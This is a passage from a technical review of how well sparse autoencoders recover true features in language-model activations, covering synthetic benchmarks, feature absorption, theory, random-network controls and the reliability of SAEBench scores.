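The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs on real models to have too few latents as well. They trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts each. Two were the ReLU SAE with an activation penalty and JumpReLU. The third, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The fourth, Matryoshka, is a BatchTopK SAE that is also trained to reconstruct the activation from only its first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 latents, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. The fifth uses matching pursuit, described earlier, as its encoder.

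Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1, despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance, but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between, with similar results. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so no L0 setting gave both high recall and high precision.

The best SAE F1 was only about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels on the same kind of activations, averaged 0.974 and had a mean AUROC of 0.9999. The information could therefore be read linearly, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. They also tested the probes only on the 4,096 most common features.

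To see why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 got worse. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance for most designs and slightly lowering F1, because an SAE can save latents by mixing features that tend to occur together.

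Direction recovery can also improve while firing recovery gets worse. When the features varied more in strength, MCC improved and F1 fell for every design. Strong firings make a direction easier to find, but weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler generator whose feature directions overlapped much more. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made the features fire independently, with 20 active on average. They also gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, which nobody could do for a real model.

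In one setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In the other setting, firing rates varied by more than four orders of magnitude to imitate the many rare latents in real SAEs. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its limit on the number of active latents for every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions than a limit on the average.

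Random directions would explain almost as much of the variance here as the reported 67%. Suppose we draw 3,200 random directions unrelated to the features, pick the 20 with the largest inner products with a given activation, add them up, and scale the sum to fit. The result captures roughly 62% of the activation's squared length. Each of the 20 has a cosine of only about 0.28 with the activation, but their components along the activation add up, while their other components point in different directions and partly cancel.

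When features fire at unequal rates, an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nine features in ten. Under the firing rates that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. These omissions matter most to a researcher looking for a rare concept.

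An SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without recovering the true features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE with more latents than there are features has many ways to reconstruct every feature exactly, some of which contain none of the true directions. For a small example with two latents, let the true directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths f₁ and f₂. One latent computes 2f₁ + f₂ and has the decoder direction (2/3, −1/3). The other computes f₁ + 2f₂ and has the decoder direction (−1/3, 2/3). The output is always (f₁, f₂), so the error is zero. Yet both latents respond to both features, and each decoder direction has a cosine of only about 0.89 with the nearest true direction.

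A sparsity penalty rules out this solution because both latents fire even when only one feature is present. But the solution with the lowest penalty is not always the true one either.

### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Suppose a parent feature is present on 20% of inputs, and a child feature on 5%, always together with its parent. Let their directions p and c be perpendicular and of length 1, and let each feature have strength 1 when it is present. If the SAE has one latent for each feature, its expected L1 cost, meaning the average total activation per input, is

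0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

Alternatively, one latent can cover the parent without the child, and a merged latent can write the direction (p + c)/√2 whenever both are present. Since p + c has length √2, the merged latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The cost becomes

0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 = 0.22

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, so the penalty favours the merged one. The parent feature is present in 20 of every hundred inputs, and the parent latent now does not fire on 5 of those 20, or a quarter. This failure is called absorption, because the more specific latent now represents the general feature on those inputs.

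An ordinary SAE encoder can produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, its activation is 1 when only the parent feature is present and 0 when the child is also present. The merged latent's encoder direction can be c scaled by √2.

A researcher who measured only directions would wrongly conclude that the merged latent is the faulty one. The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so its cosine with the true direction is 1, even though its recall is 75%. The merged latent detects the child perfectly, but its cosine with the child's direction is only 0.71.

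The saving equals (2 − √2) times the child's firing rate, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. It does not depend on how common the parent is, but it is smaller if p and c point in similar directions. If the ratio of their strengths varies from input to input, a single merged latent no longer reconstructs them exactly. A limit on the number of active latents also favors merging, as the L1 penalty does, because merging lowers the average number from 0.25 to 0.20.

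The problem gets worse with more children. If a parent always occurs with exactly one of four children, each present on 5% of inputs, the sparsity penalty is 0.28 for four merged latents and 0.40 for separate latents. With merged latents, the parent latent never fires. Tang and colleagues prove the related general result that if an encoder can group each parent's children under one latent, then some encoder can also split off at least one child into its own latent.

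The derivation suggests one reason for Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, and there are too few of them for every child feature to have its own merged latent. A general latent that fires whenever the parent feature is active is therefore more useful in this group.

### What theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when an SAE must recover the true features. They studied a simplified SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no L1 penalty. They proved that the true features are an optimal solution as the chance of any given feature being present approaches zero. At that limit, an input almost never contains more than one feature, so features don't interfere with each other. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as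 there are features, the true features are the only optimal solution.

At ordinary levels of sparsity, an SAE can underestimate a feature's strength or miss the feature. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the optimal SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first. No method could determine the true strengths from this activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation.

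Another example has three features at 120° to one another, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation as the true strengths, so a better way of inferring strengths from the activation could at least have detected the second feature.

The guarantee of Cui and colleagues covers few realistic cases. It requires every pair of feature directions to be at least 90° apart, and at most 2n such directions fit in n dimensions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension. The guarantee's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' data, with 20 active at a time.

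Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, where only one latent may fire at a time. One latent fires for both features and outputs their average, (½, ½), while the other never fires. No small change to the encoder or the decoder alone reduces the error, so gradient descent can stay there. They prove that such points, which they call spurious partial minima, exist for a wide range of patterns in which one latent fires for several features. Restarting dead latents can move training away from these points. When they did this while training an SAE on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, its final loss was lower.

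### The diffuse phase

The absorption argument identifies the optimal dictionary, but a trained SAE may not learn it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested this with an experiment that MAIS, a mathematical research agenda, had specified in advance. MAIS includes a proof that with two nested features, the optimal dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the merged direction, as in the example above. The experiment tested whether the same happens with 256 features in 64 dimensions, when anywhere from none to all of them are in parent–child pairs.

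Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 in each of ten settings. Full recovery required each of the 256 features to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. No SAE achieved this, and no latent met the definition of a merged latent. At least one feature had a match in 44 runs, but there were only 215 matches out of a possible 51,200 across all runs. Reconstruction was still almost perfect. The typical feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

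In the setting with the best alignment, doubling the number of updates only raised the median best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with the small random batches that are usual in practice, covering all 165 combinations in the original plan. None recovered the full dictionary, although a third of them could not have, because they had only 128 latents.

These SAEs were far from sparse. On average, 75 to 123 latents were active on each input, counting even tiny activations, compared with only 4 to 8 true features. An SAE with more active latents than the space has dimensions can reconstruct almost anything without finding the true directions. The experiment is therefore more informative about L1 penalties that fail to produce sparse codes than about designs such as TopK that fix the number of active latents.

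The absence of merged latents is also weak evidence against absorption. A nested child appeared on only 1 input in 1,024, so merging would have had little benefit. The strengths of parent and child also varied independently, so a single merged latent could not have reconstructed both exactly.

### Dictionary error and coefficient error

A poor firing score can mean that the dictionary has the wrong directions, or that the directions are right but the encoder computes the wrong coefficients for them. The test by Choi and colleagues mentioned earlier distinguishes these cases by keeping the trained dictionary and solving for the best coefficients on each input with an iterative algorithm called FISTA. They also repeated the test on harder data.

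Their synthetic data had between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and their dictionaries had one latent per feature. The table gives their results for equally common features. Direction recovery is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features matched one-to-one, and coefficient recovery is the average correlation between their activations.

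| SAE | Features | Direction recovery | Coefficient recovery, encoder | Coefficient recovery, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the dictionary's directions are accurate, FISTA removes most of the error in the coefficients. With 12,288 features, the directions are wrong, and better coefficients hardly help. Replacing the encoder can therefore improve poor detection when the dictionary is good, but a researcher with a bad dictionary has to train a new dictionary.

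The better design also depends on how often each feature fires. ReLU found directions more accurately than TopK in the larger dictionaries above. But when Choi and colleagues made firing rates strongly unequal, TopK scored 0.76 with 3,072 features, while ReLU scored 0.33.

Their own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), uses FISTA during training as well. For each batch, it solves for sparse coefficients, then re-estimates their sizes without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. It then updates the dictionary, with an extra term that pushes apart similar directions that fire together. ConSDL recovered both directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and firing rates. However, for 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing the coefficients afterwards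 took about 22 times as long.

The features in these tests fired independently and had no hierarchy, so the results don't show whether ConSDL avoids absorption. A better solver may not prevent it, because in the parent–child example the merged dictionary has the lowest loss, and training can find it even if the encoder makes no mistakes.

### How closely synthetic data resemble real activations

The designs rank differently across the synthetic tests. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka came last instead of first. With 100 active latents, the average best cosine between true and learned directions was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. They also scored directions by one-to-one matching, used at most 45 active latents, and changed Matryoshka's training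 to reduce dead latents. Any of these differences could affect the ranking.

Results vary even more between datasets. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, so the features overlap little. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered about 84–85% of the features at a cosine of 0.95, although Tang and colleagues scored encoder rather than decoder directions. The next table compares the tests, with interference calculated as √(k/n).

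| Test | Features per dimension | Active features | Interference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1.3 | about 10 | 0.11 | 84–85% recovered by TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka; none by ReLU and JumpReLU |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 21 | 34 | 0.21 | Best F1 about 0.88 |
| Choi and colleagues | 4–16 | 60 | 0.28 | Near-perfect for ConSDL; from 0.98 to near chance for TopK |
| Plascencia | 4 | 4–8 | 0.25–0.35 | At most 4.6% recovered by ReLU, averaged over the runs in a setting |
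| Korznikov and colleagues | 32 | 20 | 0.45 | 43% or 99.9% recovered by TopK; at most 9% by the others |

BatchTopK recovered 85% of the features in the least crowded test and almost none in the most crowded. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how many are active at once, so we can't tell which of these tests is closest to a real model. We therefore can't use a recovery rate of 8% or 85% on synthetic data to estimate the rate for an SAE trained on real activations.

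Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when every feature is linear by construction is very unlikely to work on a real model. This reasoning is strongest for failures that come from structure real models probably share, such as hierarchy, and weaker for failures caused by overlap, because real models may have less of it. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and that in larger models even trillions of features would overlap less. Training may also arrange features to limit interference, as it did in the toy networks described earlier, whereas these generators mostly start from random directions.

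Real activations are harder in other respects. Some features need more than one dimension, and massive activations put most of the variance along a single direction. None of these generators deliberately includes either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

Some synthetic findings also hold in language models, where Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs have poor latents despite good reconstruction, and supervised probes outperform SAE latents. Other findings have not held on real data. TopK's large lead in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues disappeared on real activations, where partly random versions of the TopK SAE scored nearly as well as the trained one. ConSDL came close to perfect recovery on synthetic data, but on four real language and vision models, its dictionaries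 from separate training runs had an average matched cosine of 0.84. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than synthetic data, with more unequal firing rates, and some structure that is not a sparse sum of directions.

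## Testing dictionaries on real networks

For some real networks, researchers know a variable that the network has to track and can compute its value on every input, so they can check whether a dictionary contains it. For a model trained on board games, the variable is the state of the board. For a task whose circuit researchers have already traced, it is a variable the circuit uses. For an ordinary language model, it can be a fact, such as which continent a city is in. Researchers can also run negative controls, in which they randomize part of the dictionary or the network itself and check whether the score drops.

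### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. Both transformers had been trained only on lists of moves, which don't show the board. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes recover the board almost perfectly from either model's activations, so both networks very likely represent it. The chess board can be described with 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and the Othello board with 128.

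The SAEs received two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the highest F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to list the latents that indicate each property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, it predicts a property whenever any latent on that property's list fires, and the score is the F1 of the predicted boards. The table shows the best result for each method.

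| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be low while reconstruction is high if several latents each detect part of the same property. Suppose five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 is 0.33, even though together they detect the knight every time. The SAEs evidently captured most of the board, but seldom with a single latent for each combination of piece and square.

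SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, but they did no better on the usual measures of sparsity and of how well the network predicted moves from the SAEs' reconstructions.

The board state is known exactly, but the researchers choose which properties to score. A latent that detects a pinned piece gets no credit on a list of which piece is on each square, so Karvonen and colleagues added a second list of strategic properties for chess. The labels also have to match the variables the network uses. These networks mostly represent pieces as "mine" and "yours", as in the earlier Othello example, so the researchers used only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" always means White's. The SAEs were ReLU and Gated designs from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current SAEs, but the testbed is still in use. For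 example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies how to detect rule violations in the Othello model.

### A known circuit

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task that GPT-2 Small performs on ordinary English. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research had found the attention heads responsible. Some detect which name occurs twice and where, and others then copy the remaining name. Three attributes therefore describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first.

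Makelov and colleagues first built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that property, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the overall average and the three relevant vectors approximates any activation in the circuit. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that really contained Anna. The two interventions led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time. This dictionary is a stronger reference than a set of labels because they had shown that its vectors control the model's predictions.

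The next test did not assume that the SAE latents matched the three attributes. For each edit, a search chose which latents to remove and add to bring the activation closest to the target. Edits using SAEs trained on the task's prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name, but they needed more changes than edits using the supervised dictionary, which swap one vector for another. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, even though many latents detected the attributes well.

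Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. These were much worse at controlling the model than ordinary task SAEs, so the test could distinguish learned directions from random ones. The general-text SAEs did only about as well as those with random directions. However, the researchers had not tuned any of these SAEs thoroughly.

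The known circuit also helped explain one failure. At one attention head, both names affected the output about equally, but the SAEs learned many latents for the non-repeated name and few for the repeated one. The vectors for the non-repeated name were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. A dictionary can therefore miss a variable that affects the model's output because another variable in the same activation has slightly longer vectors.

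### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, each city has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The aim is to find a part of the activation that carries one attribute without the others.

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain latents carry the continent. They run the model on a prompt about Paris, but replace the values of those latents at the city's last token with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL scores both requirements:

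cause = share of edits that give the target attribute its new value

isolation = share of edits that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

score = (cause + isolation) / 2

Suppose the researcher makes this edit for 100 pairs of cities. The continent changes correctly in 80 cases, the language stays the same in 90, and the country stays the same in 70. Cause is 0.80, isolation is (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80, and the score is 0.80. An edit that does nothing has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also scores 0.5, so a useful method has to score higher than that.

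In 2024, the SAE scored 0.49 for unseen entities and 0.47 for unseen prompts on Llama2-7B, while the best method scored 0.60 and 0.66. The best method had a large advantage because it learned a subspace by training directly on the outcomes of the kind of edits the test uses. The SAE had only 16,384 latents, and a classifier chose which of them to edit. By 2026, Korznikov and colleagues had reported 0.72 for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, in a version of the test that learns which latents to swap. The model, the SAE and the selection method all differ, so better dictionaries may explain only part of the increase.

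The correct answers in RAVEL are known, but nobody knows whether the model stores these facts separately. None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. A low score on such a pair may reflect how the model stores the two facts, so an SAE's failure counts most against it when another method succeeds on the same pair.

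### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs need to learn good directions to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions, with the same data and settings:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
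- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about normal training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's decoder directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the interpretability test, one language model described each of 200 latents from its top examples, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse probing test used k-sparse probes with k = 1 to detect concepts such as a profession or a programming language. The causal editing test used RAVEL.

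Among the restricted versions, the soft-frozen decoder scored highest on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE) and causal editing (0.73, against 0.72). The frozen decoder scored highest on sparse probing (0.69, against 0.72). The table gives the full results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three random starts.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
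|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every metric, but the soft-frozen SAE's interpretability and editing scores alone gave no reason to doubt its directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They intend this as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and comparing them on each metric separately.

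### Random networks

A more drastic control randomises the network rather than the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained transformers and still found latents that looked interpretable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this result among similar ones for probes, circuits and other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them.

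The paper's remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Comparing a trained network with 20 randomised ones can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained token embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to what the tokens already provide.

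*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing on every layer of the language model BERT, but none significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. For the coordinates of places, probes on the token embeddings of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variance. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly increased it.

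### What a high baseline implies

A trained network can still contain the information being tested for when a random network also scores well. Much information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings, and it survives a pass through random layers. Many SAE latents may also reflect information in the embeddings, since a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. The trained network's contribution is the difference between its score and the random network's.

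The restricted SAEs are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should fire, which is all that sparse probing uses. The directions of the frozen decoder in the table were also sampled to match the covariance of real activations, so they tended to align with the directions in which activations vary most.

A soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. If r is the random starting direction, the latent's direction can be 0.8r + 0.6w, where w is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Since nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to r, training can give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, far above the chance level of about 0.09 for a best match. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough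 to detect or edit a concept. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine with a feature from about 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

The soft-frozen result is therefore weak evidence that SAEs learn nothing. It is much better evidence that these scores cannot verify that a latent points in the right direction, since a latent at least 50° away from its feature can apparently score as well as a fully trained one. This matters when comparing an SAE's decoder directions with mean differences or token directions.

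The headline figures also understate how often fully trained SAEs did better. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. These significance tests used only three runs per version and assumed roughly normal scores. Under the p-value formula above, three random runs could not give a value below 0.25. Twenty runs could give one below 0.05, but each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

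Some of the apparent ties are uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 on causal editing and the restricted versions scored 0.49 to 0.51. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so none of them showed much ability to edit the model.

Other tasks clearly separate trained from random. With a randomised network, board reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in chess and from 0.95 to 0.08 in Othello, probably because the latest move does not reveal the whole board and the network has to work it out from all the moves so far. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise suggests tasks whose answer is not linearly readable from the tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues randomised the network, not the SAE, so their result does not show how a frozen decoder would do on the trained network. On the name-copying task, which does provide that comparison, SAEs with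 random decoder directions did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random control is still a weak test. Several incompatible explanations can beat it and fit the data equally well, and researchers cannot choose between them with better statistics. They need to either restrict which explanations are allowed or make interventions for which the explanations predict different results.

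### Does the model behave the same on reconstructions?

Instead of testing individual latents, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, test the dictionary as a whole. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how well it predicts the next token. They also record which latents appear in a calibration sample, and allow the SAE to use only those. From these measurements they derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss:

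loss of the original model ≤ loss with the SAE + reconstruction gap + Δη + sampling error

The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. η is the share of new inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that such an input could cause, about 17 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. The SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Measuring the original model directly would give a tighter bound but no information about the SAE.

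The results for Llama-3-8B depended heavily on the layer. The model's own loss was 5.29 bits per token, compared with 16.97 bits for uniform guessing. The last column gives the bound without the sampling error, which shrinks as the test sample grows.

| Layer | Loss with SAE | Reconstruction gap | Same top prediction | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
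| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

The SAEs at layers 4 to 16 fail no matter how much data the researcher collects, while those from layer 20 onwards can pass. The later SAEs' reconstructions were more accurate, and the remaining layers amplified their errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less. The procedure keeps only the largest latents on each token, which a given SAE may not have been designed for, and this could explain some of the poor results in early layers.

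Passing is a weak guarantee, since the SAE at layer 20 passes even though the model's top prediction changes on 64% of tokens. The bound effectively includes the reconstruction gap twice, once on its own and once within the loss with the SAE. Ignoring η, an SAE can therefore pass with a gap of up to (16.97 − 5.29)/2, or about 5.8 bits per token. The measured gap and the share of unchanged predictions are more informative than whether the SAE passes.

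Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to the model's predictions and do not claim that individual latents are interpretable or causally meaningful. That limit is necessary because even restricted SAEs can preserve predictions. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the language model on reconstructions, soft-frozen SAEs preserved its predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better.

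## Whether benchmark scores track dictionary quality

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually support it with scores on a shared benchmark that uses real language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard one and has eight evaluations. Four cover reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL editing and the removal of dangerous biology knowledge. The other four work as follows.

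Sparse probing fits k-sparse probes to the SAE's latents and measures how accurately they classify new texts. The default version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns gender along with profession. The researcher sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set:

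SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.33.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe per class, such as one per profession. Zeroing the N latents most relevant to dentists should lower the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the others. The score is the targeted probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes, so drops of 0.12 and 0.03 give a score of 0.09.

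Automated interpretability, or autointerp, tests whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict whether it fires on a passage. Korznikov and colleagues used this kind of test. Here, each latent has 14 test passages, ten of them random, so always answering "no" would score about 0.71.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight evaluations at the usual sparsity levels, despite worse reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK. The five include SCR and TPP, so part of the case for Matryoshka depends on whether those two scores are reliable.

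### Repeating one evaluation

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, autointerp and RAVEL. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench. In the first test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

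| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
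| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives a gap between the scores of two SAEs, each scored once. If the SAEs were equally good, noise would produce a gap at least this large only 5% of the time. This gap equals 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, where s is the standard deviation. The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

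For TPP at N = 50, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Karvonen and colleagues used N = 20 for their main results. At that setting, this SAE had a mean score of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.016, which makes the smallest reliable difference 0.063, so even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse.

RAVEL's combined score had a standard deviation of 0.001, much lower than those of the two scores it averages, cause (0.019) and isolation (0.018). If the errors in those two scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The errors must almost cancel, so runs whose edits succeed more often also disturb other attributes more.

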